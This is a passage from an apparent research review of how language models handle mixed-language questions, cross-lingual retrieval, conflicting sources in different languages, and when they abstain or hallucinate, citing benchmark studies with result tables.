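In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models on reading comprehension, on MMLU exam questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in the English texts with the matching Arabic, German, French or Chinese nouns. They also put English nouns into texts in those four languages. The table gives average accuracy for Arabic.

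| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69% | 65% | 66% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| ALLaM 7B | 58% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% | 48% | 35% |

English texts were harder for every model when they contained Arabic nouns. Using English nouns in Arabic texts made them easier, most of all for Mistral, which is weak in Arabic, and least for ALLaM, which was built for Arabic.

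Mixing languages seems to lower accuracy in itself, at least in English sentences. The French and German results don't quite fit the simpler explanation for these figures, that models do better the more English they see. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 68% on texts entirely in French but 65% on English texts with French nouns, and Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern with a smaller difference.

Mohamed and colleagues expected scores to fall more when switches ignored grammar, so they also replaced about a fifth of the words, chosen at random. The scores fell by roughly the same amount as when they replaced nouns. Nouns may matter more to the meaning than randomly chosen words, which would offset any benefit from keeping the grammar intact.

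Telling models that the text mixed two languages had very different effects on different models. Qwen 2.5 72B rose to 70–72%, slightly above its score in plain English. The plain English test had no such instruction, so the instruction probably helped the model in other ways besides handling mixed text. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 67% to 50% on English with Chinese nouns. Extra training on about 14,600 mixed-language examples was more dependable, but Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost up to 11 points, regained only 3 or 4.

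### Which language supplies the grammar

People who mix languages often build a sentence on the grammar of one language and insert words from another. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the two possible arrangements. One of their examples asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*:

| Grammar | Inserted words | Question |
|---|---|---|
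| English | Korean | Who wrote 오만과 편견? |
| Korean | English | 누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요? |

The resident's question about the library is of the second kind, with Cantonese grammar and English words.

The English questions came from SimpleQA Verified, and the mixed versions came from CodeMixQA, a 2026 collection by Winata and colleagues. Park and colleagues used 955 questions and nine languages, including Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Toba Batak, spoken in Indonesia. Ten open-weight models answered from memory. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the wording of the reply overlaps with that of the reference answer.

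| Form of the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely English | 14.8 |
| English grammar, other words inserted | 11.3 |
| Other grammar, English words inserted | 8.7 |
| Entirely in the other language | 6.7 |

All the scores are low because SimpleQA Verified is difficult for models of this size. They fall in the same order as the Arabic results above, although three Qwen models scored slightly lower with English words inserted than in the other language alone.

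Some of the gap between the two mixed forms could come from the scoring. A model that answers a Korean sentence in Korean would write Jane Austen's name in Korean script, so its answer would share no words with an English reference answer.

The researchers also examined the models' internal states, using a measure they call anchor bias:

anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other-language version

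A positive value means the model represents the mixed question more like the English one. After an adjustment that makes models comparable, the values averaged +0.25 for questions with English grammar and −0.32 for questions with the other language's grammar. Questions with English grammar also contained more English, about 59% of tokens against 40%. But the difference in values remained when the researchers compared only questions with a fairly even mix, which they did for two models.

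Park and colleagues conclude that the grammatical frame matters more than the mix of words, but one of their checks weakens this. When they kept the words the same and changed only the order, the language of the words determined whether the value was positive or negative, and the grammar affected only its size. The borrowed words therefore matter as well as the grammar.

They then developed a correction called CANVAS, which moves a model's representation of the non-English words towards that of the English ones in the last 30% of its layers. Scores rose across the models. Moving towards English makes sense for questions that models answer best in English, but it could be the wrong direction for questions about the Tsing Shek library, whose opening date appears only in Chinese. RegioZH, which includes local expressions, found only a hint that mixing languages helps in some regions and hurts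 in others, so there is little direct evidence on mixed-language questions about local Chinese facts.

### Searching with a mixed question

Most modern search systems convert the question and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Older systems such as BM25 match words. Both kinds have trouble with questions that mix languages.

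In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewrote English search questions by hand, mixing in Chinese or Japanese, and left the English documents unchanged. For example, "Should teachers get tenure?" became "Should teachers get 终身教职?" The scores below are for the Chinese mixture and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

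| Search system | Debate topics, English | Debate topics, mixed | Covid research, English | Covid research, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| e5-large-v2 (mainly English) | 42.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 50.4 |
| Arctic-Embed-l-v2.0 (multilingual) | 64.1 | 54.9 | 83.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (multilingual) | 75.8 | 68.6 | 94.7 | 89.7 |

BM25 fails because a term like 终身教职 matches no word in an English document about tenure. Multilingual embeddings reduce the problem but don't remove it. Across four collections, every system did worse on average with Chinese-English questions, by 2.4 to 12.4 points. The two collections in the table have only about 50 questions each, but the drop is consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

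The resident's search is different because the useful document is in Chinese. Zeng and colleagues tested a similar case by adding English to Chinese questions and searching Chinese documents. Three multilingual systems scored 4.6 to 7.9 points lower. So English words may help a model understand a sentence in another language but make a search worse, since "library" has to match 圖書館.

Vocabulary is part of the problem. Adding common Chinese words to two English-only systems recovered about two-thirds of what they had lost on Chinese-English questions. The same method recovered only about 40% for Japanese.

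### When the document is in the other language

A retrieval system can also miss a document in another language when the question is entirely in English. Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, studied this with two collections from official United Arab Emirates websites, one of laws and one of travel advice. Every page existed in both Arabic and English, and the researchers kept one version of each at random. They generated about 3,600 questions, half in each language, regardless of which version of the page they had kept.

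The search system picked 20 passages for each question, a second program narrowed them to five, and the language model Qwen 2.5 14B wrote an answer from those. The table shows the results for laws with two widely used embedding models, BGE-M3 and M-E5. "Found" means that a passage with the answer was among the first 20.

| Question | Law | BGE-M3: found | BGE-M3: right answer | M-E5: found | M-E5: right answer |
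|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 67% | 88% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 30% | 41% | 22% |
| English | English | 86% | 68% | 88% | 70% |

People who asked in English got a correct answer less than half as often when the law was available only in Arabic as when it was in English. With BGE-M3, asking in Arabic about a law written in English caused no such drop.

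The embeddings could match an English question to an Arabic passage well enough. When Amiraz and colleagues restricted the search to the language of the right document, the success rate was nearly the same for all four combinations of question and document language. The problem came from ranking the two languages together, because English passages about other laws scored higher than the Arabic passage about the right law and filled the 20 places in the results.

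The researchers addressed this by reserving ten places in the search results for each language. This increased the share of questions for which the search found the right passage by 3 to 5 percentage points with BGE-M3 and by about 20 with M-E5, with no significant loss when the question and document were in the same language. However, their collections were half Arabic and half English, and it is less clear how to divide the places when a search covers many languages or one language has far more pages.

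### How a missed document becomes a wrong answer

In the Arabic-English study, losses accumulated at each stage. Out of 100 questions about laws, BGE-M3 found the right passage for 82. The second program kept it among the final five for about 73, and the language model answered about 58 of those correctly. The language model answered 60 correctly in total, so it seldom succeeded without the right passage.

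When the search failed to find relevant passages, the model answered about 10% of questions correctly. With no documents, it answered 27% of the legal questions correctly. Irrelevant passages appear to be worse than none, but the comparison isn't quite fair because questions on which the search fails may also be harder to answer from memory.

Another possible explanation is the instructions, which limited the model to information from the passages and prohibited it from referring to the passages in its reply. A model that follows these instructions can't use what it learned in training, and it has no obvious way to tell the user that the passages lack the answer.

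If an English search for the Tsing Shek library returns five pages about other Hong Kong libraries, and one of those libraries opened in 1992, a model with those instructions may well give 1992 as the opening date. It could even cite a real page that does not support the date. Amiraz and colleagues counted both refusals and false answers as wrong, so their figures do not measure how often the model made something up. NoMIRACL, covered in the next section, tests that directly.

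### One article with the fact, or two that disagree

*Where's Waldo?*, published in October 2026, starts from the point where the search has succeeded and the model has documents in two languages. Its test, WALDO, measures query-language preference, a model's tendency to follow the source written in the language of the question. The researchers built it in three steps:

1. They found edits that had added a fact to a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia article since 2020, where the English article on the same subject still lacked it.
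2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a question about the fact in both languages.
3. For a second version of the test, the same model inserted a false version of the fact into a copy of the English article.

This produced 11,888 question pairs. Each model received both articles in random order, then the question in one language or the other. The score is the share of replies that give the original fact.

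To stop models from answering from memory, the researchers used only facts dated after a model's training data ended, and only questions the model got wrong in both languages without the articles. That left 968 pairs for GPT-5.5 and 5,129 for the older GPT-4o.

When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five larger models, which the researchers class as closed-source, mostly found it in the other article, whichever language the question was in. GPT-4o still scored about 10 points lower on Chinese and Japanese facts when asked in English. The drop was larger for three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, at 12.1 points for Qwen3, 15.9 for Llama 3.1 and 18.2 for Aya Expanse, even though Aya was trained specifically for many languages.

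When the articles disagreed, the language of the question had a large effect on all eight models, with an average gap of 55.7 points. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores.

| Other language | English article lacks the fact: asked in the other language | English article lacks the fact: asked in English | Articles conflict: asked in the other language | Articles conflict: asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
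| French | 100.0% | 96.2% | 81.5% | 20.4% |
| Chinese | 99.3% | 99.3% | 87.5% | 23.9% |
| Japanese | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 25.0% |
| Korean | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% | 17.0% |
| Bengali | 95.6% | 99.3% | 88.5% | 19.8% |

GPT-5.5 can clearly read all five languages, so its low scores in the last column don't come from failing to understand the text. The preference also shows no sign of fading in newer models. The gap was larger for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-4o in four of the five languages, though the two models answered different sets of questions.

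### One conflict from both sides

Cinnamoroll is a cartoon dog owned by the Japanese company Sanrio. The Japanese Wikipedia article dates the launch of the character's YouTube channel to 3 March 2023, and the altered English article dates it to 7 April. Given both articles, a model with a strong preference for sources in the query language answers 3 March when asked in Japanese and 7 April when asked in English, so neither user has reason to suspect that there is another date.

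In this set-up the true fact is always in the non-English article, so the researchers repeated the test with the true fact in the English article and the false one in the other. The preference reversed as expected. This means the models don't simply favor or disfavor English sources. GPT-5.5 gave the true fact for 76.5% of English questions and 20.4% of non-English questions, and the gap was between 45 and 65 percentage points for every model.

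When both articles contained the same fact, the gap almost disappeared in the larger models. When the researchers added four web pages to the two articles for 100 of the questions, the gap remained when the articles conflicted, and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in the other language and 16.8% in English. For the three small models, they found no reliable link between the preference and the order or length of the articles, or whether the question concerned local culture.

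Following the article in the user's language isn't always a mistake, because a model that has two articles and no other evidence often can't determine which date is right. The best reply would give both dates and name the source of each. The researchers agree that a model should disclose such conflicts, but their test couldn't record whether it did, because the instructions required a single sentence and a citation to one article, and the grader recorded only whether each reply matched the original fact. The results therefore show which article a model follows when it has to choose, but not how often GPT-5.5 would mention the disagreement in an ordinary conversation.

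### Training the preference away

The researchers tried two remedies on the three small models. The first switches off a few attention heads, the separate units that carry out a model's attention. Switching off eight heads that seemed to contribute most to the preference reduced the gap by about 5 points on average, compared with 1 or 2 points for eight chosen at random.

The second remedy, extra training, worked far better. The models learned to give the original fact when asked in English and, in one version, to avoid the planted one. In Llama 3.1, this cut the gap from 63.0 percentage points to 1.5. The reduction of "up to 61.5%" in the abstract is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 98%.

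That result doesn't show that the models can resolve a real disagreement, where either source may be right and nobody has labelled the answer in advance. During training, the true fact was always in the non-English article, so a model could close the gap by learning to trust that article every time. The remedy also worked with the roles swapped, but if the researchers retrained the models for that test, the models could have learned the opposite rule just as easily. They could also have learned to recognise sentences that GPT-5.6-Terra had planted, which wouldn't help with a real disagreement either.

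Sources can conflict even when all of them are correct. The district minutes could date the Tsing Shek library from the day it admitted readers, while an English page dates it from the official ceremony. A model trained to choose one date would then leave out the explanation the user needs, which is that the two dates refer to different events.

### Translating everything into one language

A chatbot can also translate the question, the documents or both before it answers. Perfectly translating Zeng and colleagues' mixed-language questions back into English would restore the original English scores, a gain on the debate topics of about 20 points for e5-large-v2 and 7 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But the chatbot has to choose the right language, because translating the resident's question into English would make Chinese minutes harder to find.

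Studies differ on whether translating documents helps. Amiraz and colleagues report that Ranaldi and colleagues got better answers by translating the question and documents into English and the answer back, but that Wu and colleagues found this fails with weaker translators, such as medium-sized language models. Chirkova and colleagues found that multilingual embeddings worked better than translating and then searching in one language. These findings may be compatible, because the benefit of translating depends on how many errors the translator adds.

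Translating the evidence helps a strong model little when only one document contains the fact. GPT-5.5 scored above 95% on such questions in WALDO without translation, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did almost as well in ECLeKTic when given the original article. Translation could help small models more, but a better system would have to do it for them.

When documents conflict, models appear to favor the one in the same language as the question. Translating the documents into one language removes that cue. If both Cinnamoroll articles were in English, neither would match the question better, and the two dates would be easier to compare. The WALDO paper did not test this, and translation would not establish which date is correct.

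Translation can also remove information that helps to settle the matter. Chinese minutes from the district are probably a better source for a library's opening date than an English travel page, but the difference is less obvious once both are in English. Different English versions of 青石 could make one place look like several, or make the Hong Kong district and the mainland town look like the same place. Year 76 in a Taiwanese document means 1987, but could easily be translated as 1976.

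For a local question, it would be safer to search in both languages, reserve some of the results for each, and give the model the original passages along with any translations. The chatbot could then show the Chinese sentence that contains the date, and a user who reads Chinese could check it.

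## Tests of whether a model admits that evidence is missing

When a search fails, a chatbot can tell the user so or make up an answer. The tests in this section tell the two replies apart, using four kinds of question:

| What is wrong | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied passages lack the answer | The model gets five passages about other Hong Kong libraries and has to answer from them when the Tsing Shek library opened | The passages don't give the date |
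| The thing asked about does not exist | When did the Tsing Shek Maritime Museum open? | I know of no such museum |
| The fact exists, but the model has not learned it | When did the Tsing Shek library open? (no documents supplied) | I don't know |
| The question cannot be answered as posed | When did the 青石 library open? (no sign of which 青石 the user means) | Do you mean the one in Hong Kong or the one on the mainland? |

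A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. When a test supplies passages, the model only has to read them to see whether they contain the answer. When a question is ambiguous, a careful reader can spot the flaw in its wording. The question about the library's opening date offers no such clue, so the model has to judge from its own memory whether it has learned the date. Questions about places with little documentation are usually of this last kind, which is also the hardest to test.

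### Two rates that belong together

Every reply falls into one of four groups:

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Right or wrong answer | False abstention |
| **Unanswerable question** | Hallucination | Correct abstention |

The hallucination rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers. The false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines to answer. In this section, a hallucination is usually an answer the model had no basis for. The answer is either unsupported by the passages the model was given or false because the question asks about something that doesn't exist.

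Neither rate means much alone, since a model that always declines never hallucinates.

When a test asks about facts a model may not have learned, whether it should answer or decline depends on the model. Researchers often have the model propose an answer and then decide whether to keep it. Declining is correct if the proposed answer was wrong. The share of correct decisions is called abstain accuracy, and it can be high even for a model that knows very little. For example, a model that is right on 30% of questions in one language and 80% in another would score 70% in the first language and 20% in the second if it declined every question.

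### Two models that differ mainly in how often they decline

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models in English for short descriptions of people, businesses, paintings and other things chosen at random from Wikidata. Each question also asked for three specific facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A program first sorted the replies into abstentions, replies that broadly resembled the Wikipedia description, and replies that did not, which it counted as hallucinations. It then checked the three facts in the replies that resembled the description.

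| | Resembles the description | Abstains | Hallucinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% |

A ranking by the first column would put the two models level, yet Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often. (The 38.8% is not a measure of correct facts. In the replies that passed the first stage, both models got about half the requested facts wrong or left them out.)

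Llama seems to have abstained more often on questions it would have answered wrongly. It hallucinated on 43.6% of the questions it attempted, and Gemma on 60.2%. If the two models were equally accurate and Llama had abstained at random, these rates would have been about the same. However, Llama may simply be the more accurate model, and Robertson and colleagues did not test how it would have answered the questions it declined. The first-stage program also agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time, so the exact tie at 38.8% is partly luck.

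Stronger models also differ in how often they decline to answer. GPT-5-mini declined 49.7% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 10.1%, but both hallucinated on about 8% of those they attempted.

### When the supplied passages lack the answer

NoMIRACL is a test in 18 languages, including Chinese, Swahili, Yoruba and Telugu. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, built it with 31 native speakers as follows:

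1. A native speaker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article in their language and wrote a question.
2. A combination of three search systems picked up to ten passages from the Wikipedia in that language.
3. Native speakers judged whether each passage answered the question.
4. Questions with no relevant passage went into one set, and questions with at least one went into another. The two sets have about 24,800 and 31,200 questions.
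5. A model received a question with its passages and had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know".

The unanswerable questions are natural questions for which the search found no answer. One asks what "AC" stands for on a calculator button. The search found the article on calculators, which did not explain the label.

To save money, the researchers used at most 250 questions from each set in each language. On average, Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17.4%, followed by Llama 3 8B at 26.8% and GPT-4 at 35.5%. Llama 2, Orca 2 and Aya-101 all exceeded 80%. But Mixtral and Llama 3 8B failed to recognise the answer in more than 40% of cases where it was present. GPT-4 had the best balance between the two kinds of error. All these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models behave.

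Swahili and Yoruba had the lowest hallucination rates. Thakur and colleagues suggest that these languages' small Wikipedias offer few passages that resemble the question, which makes it easy to see that the answer is missing. Their results for Mistral 7B point to another explanation. The last column averages the two rates, so a model that ignored the passages would score 50%.

| Mistral 7B | Hallucination | False abstention | Average |
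|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 8.0% | 25.4% |
| Chinese | 45.2% | 13.2% | 29.2% |
| Swahili | 14.8% | 57.6% | 36.2% |
| Yoruba | 23.6% | 50.0% | 36.8% |
| Bengali | 63.2% | 20.4% | 41.8% |
| Telugu | 74.0% | 17.6% | 45.8% |

In Swahili and Yoruba, Mistral said "I don't know" to many questions, including at least half of those it could have answered from the passages. It was worse than in English at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In Telugu it was worse still, but it erred towards "yes", meaning that the passages contained an answer. A model working in a low-resource language can therefore say "I don't know" too often or too rarely. Judged by hallucination rate alone, Swahili would have looked like Mistral's best language of the six.

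Changing the instructions mostly reduced one type of error but increased the other. Repeating the task at the end of the prompt lowered Mistral's average false abstention rate from 25.5% to 10.3% but raised its hallucination rate from 40.0% to 55.9%. Asking for an explanation had the opposite effect. Training on NoMIRACL's examples made Mistral worse on both measures.

NoMIRACL is a limited test for local facts because the models never wrote an answer. A "hallucination" here means wrongly replying "yes" when asked whether the passages contain the answer. A model that made this error might still have detected that the answer was missing if it had been asked to write down a specific fact, such as a date.

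### When the thing does not exist

Testers can be sure that a question has no answer if they invent its subject. Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 names for *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and the names of real events became "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept a name only if it appeared nowhere in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

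They then asked models whether the thing exists, what it is, and when and where it happened or began. Any reply other than an abstention counted as a hallucination. The table shows hallucination rates for a set of invented events, works and places.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
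| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 38.0% | 25.7% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

Most models did best when asked directly whether a place or event exists. When asked "Where did the Delta Air train crash happen?", which presupposes the crash, Gemma 3 12B accepted the premise and placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Someone who is unsure whether a place or event is real may therefore get a more reliable answer by asking that first.

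Larger and newer models were not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B hallucinated more than Llama 3.1 8B on all four questions, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did slightly or much worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B was also the cautious model in KGHaluBench, so its tendency to decline seems to carry over between tests. However, the models that declined most often to answer about invented things also tended to decline more often about common, real ones.

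Abstentions can contain false statements. Jung and Gonen checked 64 by hand and found false information in 17% of them. One response from Qwen3 8B, for example, correctly cast doubt on the train crash but then described a Delta plane that a derailment had supposedly grounded in 2017.

### Does behaviour on invented things predict behaviour on rare ones?

If a model's abstention rate on invented things predicts its rate on obscure real ones, testers could study obscure facts without looking up thousands of answers. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on invented things with rates on rare real things, which appear at most 15 times in the Dolma text corpus, and on common ones, which appear at least 500 times. With eight models, four questions and two sets of names, they had 64 pairs of rates for each comparison. The correlation between rates on invented and rare things was 0.777, and between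 rates on invented and common things it was 0.306.

A correlation of 0.777 means that abstention on invented things accounts for about 60% of the variation in abstention on rare ones. Models also declined in similar ways in both cases, such as by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo. This is good evidence that models treat rare and invented things alike, although the 64 pairs come from only eight models and are far from independent.

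But the correlation concerns how often models decline and doesn't measure how often their answers about rare things are true. Declining is always right for an invented battle but may be a false abstention for a rare real one. A model with a very low hallucination rate on PhantomBench could therefore often refuse to discuss small but real places.

PhantomBench also tests only English, and its method would need changes elsewhere. If a tester used it for Hong Kong, its check would wrongly accept "Tsing Shek Public Library" as an invented name, because no English document mentions the library. The benchmark would then mark a model as hallucinating if it had read the Chinese minutes and correctly answered 1987.

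Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots recognise invented names, probably because the search found nothing. They warn that this may work less well outside English, where a search can also find nothing about things that exist.

### When the question itself is at fault

Search can also make abstention worse. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, put 1,188 English questions to nine models with and without a search tool. Half the questions had answers. The rest were unanswerable for one of three reasons:

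| Reason | Example | Correct abstention, no search | Correct abstention, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% |

With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, a gain of 13.3 points. Correct abstention fell by 7 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. (Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative figures.)

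Search harmed abstention most in Hermes3-3B, a small model that dropped from 60.8% to 27.5% and accounts for most of the average fall. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, gained slightly.

The content of the retrieved documents makes a much bigger difference. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated that there was none. Models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was none. But only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer.

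Statements that evidence is missing would be even rarer for local facts, because people seldom publish a page to say that nobody recorded when a library opened. A search for the missing date will return pages that contain dates for other libraries.

Missing context was by far the hardest category. Most models answered questions like "What is the capital of Georgia?" without asking what the user meant. Local questions often lack context too. The name in "When did the 青石 library open?" is also ambiguous, but far fewer people know that.

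### Does training in reasoning make abstention worse?

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled AbstentionBench in 2025 from 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They found that training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. The theory of guessing would predict this, since such training usually rewards only correct final answers.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern when they compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. They used questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering.

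The models usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning, but then kept trying to solve the problem. By contrast, the 83 volunteers in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalised any reasoning after the model had determined whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models did no worse on answerable questions. The damage seems to come from what the training rewards, and developers can reduce it without giving up reasoning.

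More reasoning before answering has no consistent effect either. On PhantomBench, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B gave a date for 56% of invented events at low reasoning effort and 38% at medium, counting only the runs that produced an answer. In Xie and colleagues' tests, o4-mini's rate of correct abstention fell from 46.6% at low effort to 45.4% at high effort, a difference of about seven questions, while the cost of each correct reply almost tripled.

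### Abstention in high-, mid- and low-resource languages

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to compare abstention across many languages. It used MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, machine-translated from English into 26 languages. Methods that work in English were much less reliable in the other languages. One method has the model give a confidence score and abstains when the score is low. With Aya-13B, a multilingual model, its abstain accuracy on MMLU was 61.3% in high-resource languages and 48.6% in low-resource ones such as Bengali and Tamil, where Aya gave the same score, for example 0.8, for almost every question.

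Their own method has the model criticise its proposed answer in three languages related to the question's language, then decide whether to keep it. In one set of experiments, abstain accuracy was 64.1% in high-resource languages, 58.6% in mid-resource ones and 44.3% in low-resource ones. Deciding at random would score 50%, so the method did worse than chance in the low-resource languages. Choosing languages from the same cultural group, instead of linguistically similar ones, raised the three figures to 64.3%, 62.0% and 53.2%.

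Whether a model abstains in English is also a poor guide to whether it should abstain in other languages. When Feng and colleagues compared parallel questions in three related languages, 74.5% of the abstentions occurred in at least two of them, compared with 48.1% for three unrelated languages.

### Better abstention in Greek than in English

A more recent experiment found that a language with less text can have an advantage. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, used 313 mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants with missing or contradictory information. They translated everything from English into French and Greek with Claude Sonnet 5 and checked the translations by hand.

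When told only to solve the problems step by step, most of the six models hardly ever recognised an unsolvable one. Two Qwen3 models did so about a quarter of the time. Both recognised more unsolvable problems and wrongly rejected fewer solvable ones in Greek than in English, even though they were worse at mathematics in Greek. The smaller model solved 52.1% of the solvable problems in English and 43.5% in Greek.

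To find out why, the researchers trained a probe to predict from a model's internal state whether a problem was solvable. The probe was slightly more accurate in English, so the models had at least as much information about solvability in English as in Greek. But the Qwen3 models' written verdicts agreed with the probe more often in Greek (72.8%, against 69.1% in English, for the smaller model). The models seem to have attempted a solution more often in English despite internal signs that there was none.

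The advantage mostly disappeared when the instructions allowed models to say that a problem was unsolvable. All six models then abstained far more often, and the Qwen3 models and Gemma 4 identified unsolvable problems at similar rates in all three languages. But they also abstained on solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. Llama-Krikri, a version of Llama adapted to Greek, identified more unsolvable problems in Greek than in English but also rejected more solvable ones. Adapting a model to a language may therefore make it more cautious in that language without making it better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

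These results don't show whether models are more honest about local facts in Greek. A model can identify "a triangle has one side of 5 cm; find its area" as unsolvable from the text alone. A question about when a Greek village school opened has an answer, but the model may not have learned it. A model could detect missing information in a problem and still fail to detect that it hasn't learned a fact. The problems also came from English and needed no knowledge of Greece. Greek has far more text online than most of the languages in Feng and colleagues' low-resource group.

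### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. In six of the search-equipped models that Xie and colleagues tested, this raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. It also saved money because the models searched less. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. When documents stating that a question had no answer were added to the search collection instead, correct abstention reached only 53.8%, probably because the search seldom ranked those documents highly.

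**Feedback in related languages.** The table shows how Feng and colleagues' method compared with feedback in other languages when GPT-4 answered translated MMLU questions.

| Language of the feedback | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| English | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Three chosen at random | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Three related languages | 78.5% | 67.8% |

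The gain in low-resource languages is about 6 points over feedback in English. Using Aya-13B to write the feedback on GPT-4's answers raised the figure again, to 71.5%, but made results worse in high-resource languages. The method takes five requests to a model for each question: one for the answer, three for feedback and one for the decision.

Some of the feedback is wrong, so *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter it. The method decides whether to abstain several times with and without feedback, and uses the feedback only if it changes the decisions enough. With GPT-4o, average abstain accuracy on translated MMLU rose from 72.5% to 73.8%. In Chinese, filtered multilingual feedback was no better than the original method (76.5% against 77.0%), but accuracy reached 80.5% with filtered feedback written only in Chinese. The method repeats the feedback and the decision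 three times in each language, which is a lot of extra computing for an average gain of about one percentage point.

**Agreement across languages.** If a model gives the same answer in many languages, that answer may be more likely to be correct. *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) translated each question into six languages, translated the model's answers back, and had the model abstain if the answers differed too much. The table compares the best model without this method to the best model with it, on 200 translated MMLU questions per language.

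| Language of the question | Without | With | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 42.0% | +71.2% |
| English | 62.0% | 71.6% | +15.5% |
| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.5% | −11.6% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.4% | −24.6% |

Duwal attributes the poor result in Yoruba to bad machine translation. The gains are also smaller than they look, because the two columns measure different things. The first is ordinary accuracy. The second adds correct answers to correct abstentions and multiplies the total by the share of questions answered. Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 questions right without the method. With it, the model declines 40 questions, 35 of which it would have got wrong, and gets 30 of the other 60 right. Its score is (0.30 + 0.35) × 0.60 = 39%, so it appears to have improved even though it gives five fewer correct answers.

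Having a model abstain when its answers disagree across languages could do harm for locally documented facts. If a model learned the Tsing Shek date from Chinese minutes and can recall it only in Chinese, it may answer 1987 in Chinese and guess five different years in English, German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. It would then abstain even though its Chinese answer was right. Agreement is a better test for facts that a model should know in every language.

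**Rewards for abstaining.** Developers can also train models with a reward for abstaining. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *c* points for abstaining. Answering earns more than abstaining, on average, only when the model's chance of being right exceeds *c*, so *c* sets the same kind of threshold as the penalty in the theory section.

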